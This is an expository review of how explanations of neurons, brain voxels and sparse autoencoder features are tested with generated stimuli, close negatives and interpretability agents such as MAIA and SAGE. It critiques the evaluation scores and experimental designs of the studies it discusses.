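Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tested verbal explanations of small parts of the human brain. Three volunteers had listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories during functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, here cubes 2.6 mm wide. For each voxel, the researchers fitted an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response to a text from a weighted sum of a language model's activations. They then took these steps:

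1. Run the encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and find the 50 with the highest predicted response.
2. Show GPT-4 a random 30 of these and ask for their common theme, to get five candidate explanations.
3. Have GPT-4 write new phrases for each candidate, and keep the candidate whose phrases most excite the encoding model.
4. Have GPT-4 write a story in which each paragraph centres on a different voxel's explanation.
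5. Show the story to the volunteer in the scanner, and compare the voxel's average response to its own paragraph with its average response to all the others.

The explanations come from top-activating examples, as in most automated interpretability, but the last two steps test them on the brain. The volunteers read the stories on a screen at roughly speaking pace. A spoken version also worked for the one volunteer who tried it, though slightly less well.

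Each volunteer's story covered 17 voxels. The response to the matching paragraph was above the baseline in 41 of the 51 voxels. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant in each volunteer. Antonello and colleagues estimated that even a perfect explanation would typically produce an increase of 0.4 to 0.7. In the volunteer who read the most stories, the response rose by 0.79 in the "measurements" voxel and by 0.60 in the "food preparation" voxel, but fell slightly below the baseline in the voxels for "surprise" and "emotion".

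These were favourable cases. From 500 voxels per person, the researchers kept the 40 on which two encoding models built from different language models agreed most closely, then picked 17 by hand for variety. In a wider search of the prefrontal cortex, the stories significantly raised activity in 47 of 73 candidate areas in one volunteer, but in only 21 of 128 in another.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because most of the other paragraphs are about something quite different. Many voxels responded to paragraphs written for related explanations, such as directions and locations. The response of one voxel labeled "birthdays" rose by 0.26 for the birthday paragraph, but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more plausibly responds to social gatherings in general. A birthday party is a social gathering, so the paragraph supports both explanations, and a paragraph about a wedding would have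 been a better test.

### Telling neighbouring regions apart

In a later experiment, the researchers did look for stimuli that separate similar brain regions. Three regions respond to descriptions of places, and stories written for any one of them also excited the other two, so the researchers searched for explanations whose stories should excite one region and suppress the others. The table shows the results for the first of two volunteers.

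| Region | Original explanation | Explanation meant to single it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | Travel and location names | Location names | Singled out |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and settings | Unappetizing foods | Singled out |
| Occipital place area | Direction and location descriptions | Spatial positioning and directions | All three responded |

The story prompts also excluded material that might excite a neighbour. For example, the story about directions could not mention specific places such as New York. Place names and directions usually occur together in ordinary text, so podcasts would rarely include one without the other.

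In the second volunteer, the new stories singled out all three regions. Microsoft Research's summary of the work, *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, reports that the method distinguished the three, but it did so in only one of the two volunteers.

The explanations in the third column describe how the regions differ, not everything each region does. This may be why a region known for responding to scenes was given the explanation "unappetizing foods". In the first volunteer, the retrosplenial cortex also responded to the story about directions, which had no place names, so "location names" cannot be the whole explanation.

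The researchers ran the same search on five regions of the language network that some neuroscientists believe all do the same job. They found no story that excited one region while suppressing the average response of the others, and took this as strong support for that belief. Their conclusion depends on how reliably the search finds a separating story when one exists. The search succeeded for the occipital place area in one volunteer but failed in the other, so a failed search is only moderate evidence that two regions are alike.

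### Digital twins and inception loops

Neuroscientists call an encoding model a digital twin when it predicts a neuron's responses accurately enough to be used in the neuron's place. They can test the model on a million images, which would be impossible with a living neuron.

The inception loop, introduced in 2019, tests a twin's predictions on the same neurons it was trained to model. In the first experiments, neuroscientists showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice and recorded more than 2,000 neurons per animal in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then used gradients to synthesise the image with the highest predicted response for each of 150 neurons. Over the following days, they showed these images to the mice and recorded the same neurons again.

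The synthesised images also tested a rival explanation, the textbook account that such neurons respond best to a Gabor patch, a small blurred pattern of stripes. Many of the images instead had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the synthesised image than to the best Gabor patch. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, while only two neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor patch.

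Researchers still use the method. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies it to find which changes to an image don't affect a neuron's response.

### Monkey neurons described in words

A twin can predict a neuron's responses without providing a readable account of them. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used twins to write such accounts for 438 neurons in macaque V1 (the primary visual cortex) and 205 in V4 (a later visual area). They included only neurons whose responses the twins predicted reasonably well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

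For each neuron, the twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each of the 15 images with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. From the captions alone, it wrote one hypothesis about what excites the neuron and, if the neuron was active enough at rest, another about what suppresses it. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond to prominent, high-contrast shapes resembling eyes.

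Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and an image generator made pictures from them. Language models are poor at specifying exact positions and angles, so the researchers also rotated, shifted and resized each picture and kept the version with the strongest predicted effect. They did the same with random photographs as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best generated image passed each threshold. Percentiles are based on each neuron's predicted responses to ImageNet.

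| Area and hypothesis | Threshold | Generated images | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excites | Above 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, excites | Above 99th | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppresses | Below 5th | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, excites | Above 95th | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, excites | Above 99th | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppresses | Below 5th | 56.6 | 23.5 |

Counting only the best image makes the test lenient towards explanations that are too broad. Suppose a tenth of the images generated from a vague description contain the feature the neuron responds to. The chance that at least one of 15 contains it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

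The baseline also seems too low for a best-of-15 comparison. At least one of 15 random photographs would exceed a neuron's 95th percentile 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation or resizing. The published 8.8% must therefore summarise the random photographs in some other way. The results at the 99th percentile are more convincing, since at least one of 15 random photographs would pass that threshold only 14% of the time. By the same calculation, the figure for suppression in V1 is hardly better than chance.

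The pipeline runs once per neuron and, unlike agents that work in several rounds, does not use the test results to revise the hypothesis. Lad and colleagues ran all the tests on the twins and call experiments on the animals an essential next step.

### Pictures of a proposed concept

With an artificial network, researchers can test the unit itself. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. Their system, SIEVE, works in three stages:

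1. **Select.** Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop each image to the area that excites the neuron, group similar crops, and use an image-and-text model to find the two best-matching concepts for each group in a fixed list.
3. **Verify.** Generate pictures of each concept and run them through the classifier.

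The test score is the activation rate:

AR = (number of generated pictures with activation above T) / (number of generated pictures)

where T is the threshold that only 1% of the original photographs exceed. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the pictures exposed a poor label that had seemed to fit.

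On ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method in the comparison. However, SIEVE discards every concept that scores below the initial average, which guarantees a higher final average. Without this verification stage, its average was 72.9%, which is probably a fairer measure of its first guesses. Discarding weak labels is still useful to someone who needs a few reliable ones.

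A low activation rate can also result from poor generated images. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, a kind of image their generator produced badly. SIEVE's average rate fell from 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes to 75.5% for the satellite network, and CLIP-Dissect's fell from 56.9% to 43.2%.

### What a response to "dogs" rules out

Suppose a neuron responds to nearly every generated picture of a dog. This is strong evidence that the neuron has something to do with dogs, but it isn't evidence against the descriptions "furry animals" or "pets", because both also predict a response to ordinary dogs.

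| Generated pictures | "Dogs" | "Pets" | "Furry animals" | Nothing to do with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dogs | active | active | active | inactive |
| Bears | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| Goldfish in bowls | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Hairless dogs | active | active | inactive | inactive |

Once the first row has ruled out the explanation in the last column, bears and goldfish are enough to separate the other three. A response to bears favours "furry animals", a response to goldfish favours "pets", and no response to either favours "dogs". But a lack of response can have other causes, such as badly drawn bears or an unfamiliar background, so it helps to add hairless dogs. "Dogs" predicts a response to them and "furry animals" predicts none, so a response would directly support "dogs" over "furry animals".

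The general method for comparing two explanations, A and B, is to generate some inputs that fit only A and others that fit only B. If A is a special case of B, as "dogs" is of "mammals", only the second kind exists. A generator that works from A alone will produce such inputs only by chance.

The activation rate estimates precision, so it can't reveal that an explanation is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that precision favours narrow explanations. For their imaginary pet neuron, "dog" and "pet" both score a perfect 1, even though "dog" covers only two of the three pictures that activate the neuron. The test reveals this only if it includes a cat.

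They turned this into a check on evaluation scores called the missing labels test. It removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the correct explanation, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. A good score should then fall. A companion test imitates explanations that are too broad. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests, and neither AUC nor MAD was among them. *CoSy*'s control photographs help show that a neuron prefers dogs to random subjects, but few of those subjects are similar to dogs.

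*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) partly compares competing explanations. It generates pictures for every label in its vocabulary and rescales the neuron's average responses so that the weakest label scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. If the average activation is 0 for the weakest label, 6 for "dogs" and 8 for "furry animals", the strongest label, then "dogs" scores 0.75. A narrow label can therefore score lower than a broader one, if the broader one is in the vocabulary. But an image generator given the prompt "furry animals" may produce mostly dogs and cats, and the two averages will then be close whichever explanation is right. A prompt for bears would separate the explanations better, because bears are furry but are not dogs.

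Prompts that exclude the topic of a competing explanation also work for text, as in the stories about directions without place names. Antonello and colleagues also had GPT-4 write stories that mentioned relationships but contained no dialogue or introspection, which normally occur alongside them. Separating these themes produced clearly different maps of brain activity.

### When the twin is wrong

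If the response comes from a digital twin, the test directly shows only what the twin responds to. Twins are often less accurate on generated stimuli than on the kind of stimuli they were trained on. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* notes that models trained on natural videos predict responses to such videos well but have difficulty with synthetic stimuli.

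The brain-scanning study has both predictions and measurements for the same stories. In the volunteer who read the most, the encoding models predicted an average increase of 1.49 standard deviations for the 17 voxels, and the measured average was 0.26. For "surprise", the models predicted an increase of 1.38, but the measured response fell by 0.14. The models were better at ranking the voxels than at predicting how much each would increase, with a correlation of 0.67 between the predicted and measured values. Much of the overestimate probably arises because paragraphs packed with a single theme are unlike podcasts.

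The problem is likely to be worse for discriminating inputs, because the best way to separate two explanations is a rare combination of features, and the twin has had the least chance to learn how the cell responds to those. For example, nearly all dogs in ordinary photographs have fur, so training on them gives the twin little evidence about how the cell would respond to a hairless dog. The twin's prediction will depend heavily on the general-purpose image network inside it.

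A rough calculation shows how much information is lost by testing the twin instead of the real cell. Suppose two equally likely explanations make opposite predictions about a picture, and each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong even if its explanation is right. A test on the real cell has an expected information gain of 0.71 bits. If the twin gives the opposite of the cell's response 20% of the time, the right explanation's prediction matches the observed response 77% of the time instead of 95%, and the expected gain falls to 0.22 bits.

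Another difficulty with the monkey study is its reliance on ImageNet. The photographs used to find each neuron's preferences came from ImageNet, as did the training data for the network inside the V4 twin. ImageNet also overlaps heavily with the training data for the captioning model and image generator. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy for every part of the system to handle. Lad and colleagues argue that this can't explain the advantage over random photographs, because those photographs went through the same twin. But they accept that the descriptions might fail on other kinds of images, such as scientific pictures or drawings.

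Comparing twins built on different networks can reveal some of these errors. In the brain-scanning study, voxels on which two encoding models agreed more closely also responded more strongly to their stories. Agreement is weaker evidence when the twins share training data, because they may also share mistakes. It is more reliable to use the twin to find a few stimuli for which the explanations predict different responses, and then show those to the living cell. Researchers who study an artificial unit don't need a twin, because they can run every picture through the network itself, as Ji and colleagues did.

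## Counterexamples and close negatives for sparse autoencoder features

The hard part of testing an SAE feature is choosing which sentences to try, since a language model can process each one in a fraction of a second. For example, a feature might fire on locks in computer programs, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Given the top-activating texts, an explainer model might produce the explanation "anything about locks". This is too broad because the feature is inactive on texts about door locks, but a test will reveal the mistake only if it includes texts like these.

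| Text | "Locks in software" | "Anything about locks" | "Anything about programming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acquire the lock before writing to the buffer" | active | active | active |
| "The soup needs more salt" | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| "He turned the lock on the door" | inactive | active | inactive |
| "The function returns a sorted list" | inactive | inactive | active |

Many pipelines draw their inactive texts at random, and nearly all random texts are like the sentence about soup. If one text in 10,000 mentions a lock outside software, a test with 50 random inactive texts has a 0.5% chance of including one. Otherwise, "anything about locks" gets a perfect score. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" refutes that explanation. It is a close negative, an input that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature. It doesn't refute "anything about programming",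 which needs a different close negative, such as the sentence about the sorted list.

### False alarms and misses

An explanation can fail in two ways. It produces a false alarm when it predicts that the unit will activate and the unit does not, as "anything about locks" does for the door example. It produces a miss when the unit activates on a text that the explanation excludes, as "locks in Java programs" would for a lock in a Python program.

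OpenAI's 2023 revision step was an early way to look for such failures, but it could find only those that GPT-4 proposed.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons for both kinds of error. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept, and only on those. The F1 score they used combines precision P and recall R:

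F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision (P) and recall (R) are both high. A broad explanation that covers every active text (R = 1), but for which only a tenth of the matching texts are active (P = 0.1), gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the plain average of P and R is 0.55. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the explanations with the highest confidence. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to process the concept in the explanation, and found little or no causal effect. This is a separate failure, because a neuron could respond to exactly the right texts without the rest of the model using it.

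### Scores that a broad explanation can pass

Some of the explanations with high error rates had scored very well on OpenAI's own test. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to how OpenAI sampled its test texts. Their extra labels test takes the correct explanation of a unit and doubles the number of inputs marked as matching it by adding random ones. The altered explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. "Anything about locks" would have the same recall and precision if software locks and other locks were equally common. A score should fall when the extra labels are added. The table gives the percentage of real units, in vision and language models, for which each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

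| Score | Units for which it fell |
|---|---|
| Recall | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs) | 53.7% |
| AUC | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 60.3% |
| F1 | 99.8% |
| Correlation, inputs sampled uniformly | 99.9% |

Oikarinen and colleagues include correlation twice, using the same formula on different samples. One sample combined 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations with 25 random ones. Suppose a unit fires on two inputs in 1,000 and the explanation wrongly covers another two in 1,000. The 25 random inputs would have only a 4.9% chance of including any of the wrongly covered ones. Over the whole dataset, the same mistake would lower a perfect correlation from 1 to about 0.71. They also replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got almost identical results.

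They then took units with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample, where 1 is perfect and chance is near 0.

Uniform sampling is therefore a sound remedy, but it takes a lot of computation for SAE features. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000, a simulator would have to process hundreds of thousands of texts to get a few dozen active ones. Close negatives are attractive because they provide informative inactive texts for a small test.

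Another check compares trained features with partly random ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept each feature's direction in the decoder, the part that rebuilds the model's activity, within 37 degrees of a random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, so this limit keeps each feature close to an arbitrary choice. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from up to 15 top-activating texts each, and a second copy used the descriptions to guess which of 100 texts activated each feature. Average accuracy was 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones.

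Half of those 100 texts activated the feature and half were random texts that did not, so the test could hardly penalise a broad description. Some of the descriptions were broad, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears because the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could still learn freely in the restricted SAEs. Their features may therefore have had sensible activation patterns and deserved their scores. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the test does respond to randomness in the encoder, the part of the SAE that matters most for it. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. Rescoring the restricted and fully trained SAEs with close negatives would show whether full training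 gives features an advantage that random negatives hide.

### Retrieving close negatives

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose sentences that do not activate a feature but are similar to ones that do. A common way to measure similarity is to have a model turn each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related meanings. A program can then find the sentences closest to an activating one and keep those that do not activate the feature. For the software-lock feature, these might include sentences about file permissions, passwords and door locks. Because these sentences come from a corpus, they can expose mistakes that neither a researcher nor a language model had thought of.

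Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that these sentences refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. Explanations tended to be too broad and to overlook that a feature can have several unrelated meanings. Both faults can arise when a single phrase is used to cover all of a feature's meanings. If a feature fires on software locks and locks of hair, for example, the phrase "locks" covers both but also covers locks on doors and canals. They propose a structured format that divides an explanation into components, which here could be "locks in software" and "locks of hair". If the feature does not fire on a sentence about a door lock, that sentence refutes "locks" but not the pair.

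They also replaced one-shot explanation with a tree-based method that refines an explanation over several rounds. The tree can hold different revisions on separate branches, so a bad revision need not affect the rest of the search. Both the component format and the tree-based explainer improved the explanations.

Close negatives are chosen because they don't activate the feature, so they can reveal an explanation's false alarms but not its misses. The explanation "locks in Java programs" would pass a test full of texts about door locks even if it were too narrow. To refute it, a researcher needs activating texts that the explanation excludes.

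Some features also fail to activate for no known reason. Tian and colleagues found features that had high-scoring explanations but did not activate on most new texts of the same kind. For such a feature, close negatives will refute every short description, and an explainer that keeps adding exceptions may overfit to the test sentences.

Scores on close negatives also shouldn't be read as accuracy on ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on software locks but not door locks, and nine out of ten locks in a corpus are software locks. The explanation "anything about locks" would have a precision of about 0.9 on that corpus, but only 0.5 in a test with 50 software locks and 50 door locks. The lower figure is useful for choosing between explanations, while the higher one is closer to how reliable the label would be for someone interpreting everyday activations.

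### Do "reasoning" features respond to reasoning?

Several research groups have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. They usually compare activations on texts that work through a problem step by step with activations on other texts, and keep the features with the largest difference. But words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's" are also more common in step-by-step reasoning, so a feature that responds only to these words would show the same difference. The top-activating texts contain both the reasoning and the words, so they can't show which of the two the feature responds to.

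In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed texts that tell competing explanations of a feature apart. They presented the work at ICML under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, does not respond to typical reasoning phrases in texts without reasoning, and responds the same way to paraphrases of the reasoning.

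They give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might learn the words instead. Suppose the model's internal state while it reasons is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring word and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread evenly over many other directions. An SAE of the classic type looks for feature activations z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

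The first term is the reconstruction error, where W contains the features' directions. The second penalizes the total size of the activations. If the features line up exactly with the directions in h, the best solution shrinks each component by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

For example, let a and b both be 1, let g spread over 100 directions, and let λ/2 be 0.3. The word's component has a size of 1, and the SAE reduces it to 0.7. The rest of the reasoning has the same overall strength, but each of its 100 components has a typical size of 0.1. Only about three in 1,000 such components exceed 0.3, so the SAE discards nearly all of them.

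This argument depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions. If a model had one direction for reasoning in general, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the direction for "wait". Ma and colleagues use the argument to motivate their experiments, which are needed to determine whether such a feature exists.

One study compared reasoning texts from two collections, one of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and one of 6,000 general questions, with ordinary text from the Pile. For each combination of model, layer and collection, it selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

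#### Inserting the words without the reasoning

In the first test, they found the tokens that activated a feature most on average and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short phrases. They then compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect. They counted a d of at least 0.8 as a large effect and a d of at least 0.2 as some effect. The table gives percentages of the selected features.

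| Model | Layer | Maths: large effect | Maths: any effect | General: large effect | General: any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 54 | 79 | 47 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 23 | 45 | 33 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 38 | 75 | 29 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 58 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 63 | 90 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 66 | 89 | 39 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |
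| Llama 3.1 8B | one layer | 37 | 83 | 26 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | one layer | 8 | 46 | 6 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | one layer | 2 | 56 | 1 | 43 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the totals for any effect, but an effect of 0.2 is small. If activations were normally distributed, a random altered passage would have a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. With an effect of 0.8, this rises to 71%. The columns for large effects are therefore better evidence that a feature responds to particular words, and their values range from 1% to 66%.

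Absolute activations follow a similar pattern. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the tokens raised the mean activation on the mathematics texts from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But a minority of very large activations dominates these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning, which suggests that the tokens typically account for about a third of the difference between the mathematics texts and real reasoning.

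A feature that responds to inserted words might also respond to something else, such as reasoning that contains no word like "therefore". The study can't rule this out for features that reacted to the tokens, because it didn't run the second test on them.

#### Writing texts to break the explanation

The second test covered features that the inserted tokens had hardly affected, up to 20 for each combination of model, layer and collection. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts.

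1. Gemini reads the feature's strongest tokens and several strongly activating reasoning texts, and suggests what pattern of language the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that keep the content and change the wording.
3. The researchers run all ten through the model. A text without reasoning counts as a success if it reaches more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counts if it stays below a twentieth of that activation.
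4. The procedure repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early once there are three successes of each kind.
5. Gemini reviews the results and classifies the feature as genuine or as a confound, meaning that it responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

Gemini classified none of the 365 features as genuine. Of these features, 248 were from the three main models (the two versions of Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model). Most searches took only one or two rounds.

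| Model | Layer | Features tested | Confounds with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 40 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 40 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 40 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | one layer | 37 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | one layer | 40 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | one layer | 40 | 36 |

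For example, feature 14872 in Gemma 3 4B fired on a text in which someone shares bananas among friends, notes that this is a division problem and writes "I should divide". It did not fire on a paraphrase that kept the arithmetic but removed the first-person planning, and which included the sentence "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." The feature also fired on a text that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." Gemini's conclusion was that the feature detects "I" or "me" together with words such as "need", "should" and "will".

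Some counterexamples are less clear. The text about tyres goes on to describe looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low, which many people would call practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One for feature 491 states that ethical risks in AI development are greatest during data collection, with no steps leading to that claim, so a genuine reasoning feature should not activate on it. Gemini both wrote these texts and judged the results, which makes such errors harder to catch.

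The search is also a hard test for a feature to pass, since Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of text and needed only three successes. Perhaps few features of any sort would pass it. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning, such as a particular programming language, would show how often it rejects a good explanation. Without that control, the result of zero out of 365 is strong evidence that these features depend on wording, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning.

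Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B and measured the model's accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. On mathematics competition questions, accuracy stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, and the largest was a drop of 24.3 percentage points. They consider changes in accuracy unreliable evidence of whether a feature represents reasoning, because a feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could change its answers without representing reasoning.

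Their conclusion applies only to features selected by comparing reasoning with other text. Such a comparison yields a hypothesis, which then needs tests like these. They do not conclude that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. That information could be spread over many features, take a form that no single direction captures, or be in a feature that also responds to wording.

### Refuting one explanation and separating two

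A counterexample shows that an explanation is wrong without showing which other explanation is right. If the software-lock feature does not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", then "anything about locks" is wrong, but "locks in software", "anything about programming" and "the word 'buffer'" all remain possible. A researcher needs a discriminating input to choose between those.

On Neuronpedia, an older model explained one feature in GPT-2 small as "phrases that mention physical or digital locks", and a newer model explained it as "instances of the word 'lock' in various contexts". The predictions below follow from the wording of the two explanations.

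| Text | Physical or digital locks | The word "lock" |
|---|---|---|
| "She changed the lock on the door" | active | active |
| "She tucked a lock of hair behind her ear" | inactive | active |
| "The deadbolt was jammed" | active | inactive |

The second and third texts distinguish between the two explanations. The first has an expected information gain of zero, but if the feature did not activate on it, that would refute both explanations. A few texts like the first are worth including, especially when a language model wrote every candidate explanation from the same top-activating examples.

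Retrieving similar sentences produces counterexamples, but these separate two explanations only by chance. In the reasoning study, Gemini generated texts designed to test whether a feature detects reasoning or only a suspected pattern. A text with the pattern but no reasoning should activate a feature that detects the pattern, but not one that detects reasoning. A paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but removes the pattern should do the reverse.

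Gemini described feature 13118 in Gemma 3 4B as responding to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The texts that activated the feature don't settle which pattern it detects. One begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately", and continues with "First", "individually" and "Then". A feature for "I need to", or for "first" followed by "then", could also have fired on this text. "The twins arrived separately" contains only one of these cues, so testing it would show whether "separately" is enough to activate the feature.

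## Language-model agents that write their own test inputs

In the reasoning study, Gemini wrote the test texts, but the researchers had already decided what to test. An agent can also come up with the explanations. It is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a program that returns a unit's activation on any text, and uses the results to decide what to do next. It proposes explanations of a unit, writes inputs to test them and revises the explanations that fail. Whether this improves on a one-shot explanation depends largely on whether the inputs can tell the explanations apart.

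### Where the search starts

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested early agents on more than 2,000 artificial functions with known descriptions. Some imitated neurons by taking a word and returning a number near 1 if it was related to a hidden concept and near 0 if it wasn't. In one run, GPT-4 got 0.98 for "car" and "bus" and almost 0 for "boat" and "airplane". It concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles, but the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 had also tried "train", which scored only 0.13. A train is a ground vehicle that doesn't use roads, so GPT-4 already had the result that separates the two explanations but overlooked it.

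Schwettmann and colleagues tested agents that chose all their own inputs and compared them with a one-shot method that received ten words, two of them related to the concept. A judge model then picked which of three inputs matched the resulting description, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Inputs available to GPT-4 | Hidden concepts | Factual relations (such as country to capital) |
|---|---|---|
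| Its own choice only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Supplied examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Supplied examples, then its own choice | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to the study of spiders. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that narrow search limited the agents' performance. The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of all the functions when it used its own inputs. Later agents therefore start from top-activating examples and use their own inputs to test explanations drawn from those examples.

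*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to real neurons in image networks. Its agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA could retrieve the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, generate new images and edit them, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. Its labels predicted activations better than labels from an earlier one-shot method, and often as well as labels from human experts with the same tools. Removing either the top images or the image generator made the labels worse.

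The evaluation pooled the image prompts written for all the competing labels of a neuron, and a language model then chose the prompts that fitted each label best and least. For example, if a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one method labels it just "trains", the language model may choose another method's dog prompt as one that shouldn't excite the neuron. The neuron's response then shows that the label leaves out dogs, which prompts written for "trains" alone would not reveal.

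Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. To partly counter this, MAIA could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments. The tools also sometimes failed. For example, a request for a flagpole without a flag could produce an image with one.

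### SAGE: four explanations at once

Han and colleagues released SAGE, the system behind the "can't" example, in November 2025. GPT-5 plays every role in it:

1. An explainer reads ten top-activating texts and writes four explanations. Its instructions ask for at least one about what should not activate the feature.
2. A designer takes one explanation and writes a text that should strongly activate the feature if that explanation is right.
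3. The system runs the text through the model and records the activation.
4. An analyser decides what to do with the explanation.
5. A reviewer checks whether each explanation has had enough tests, can request more, and combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

The analyser has four options. It accepts an explanation when the feature fires strongly as predicted, and rejects it when repeated tests fail. If the result is partly right, it refines the explanation and writes a new text. The fourth option, "refute", keeps the explanation despite its name, and tries a different text to find out why the prediction failed. A feature with several meanings can have several accepted explanations.

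Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in each of three open models. They used two measures to compare its descriptions with those from Neuronpedia's one-shot method, which were also written by GPT-5. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that push the feature above half its highest activation in the top ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between simulated and true activations on other texts, drawn from high, medium and low activation levels.

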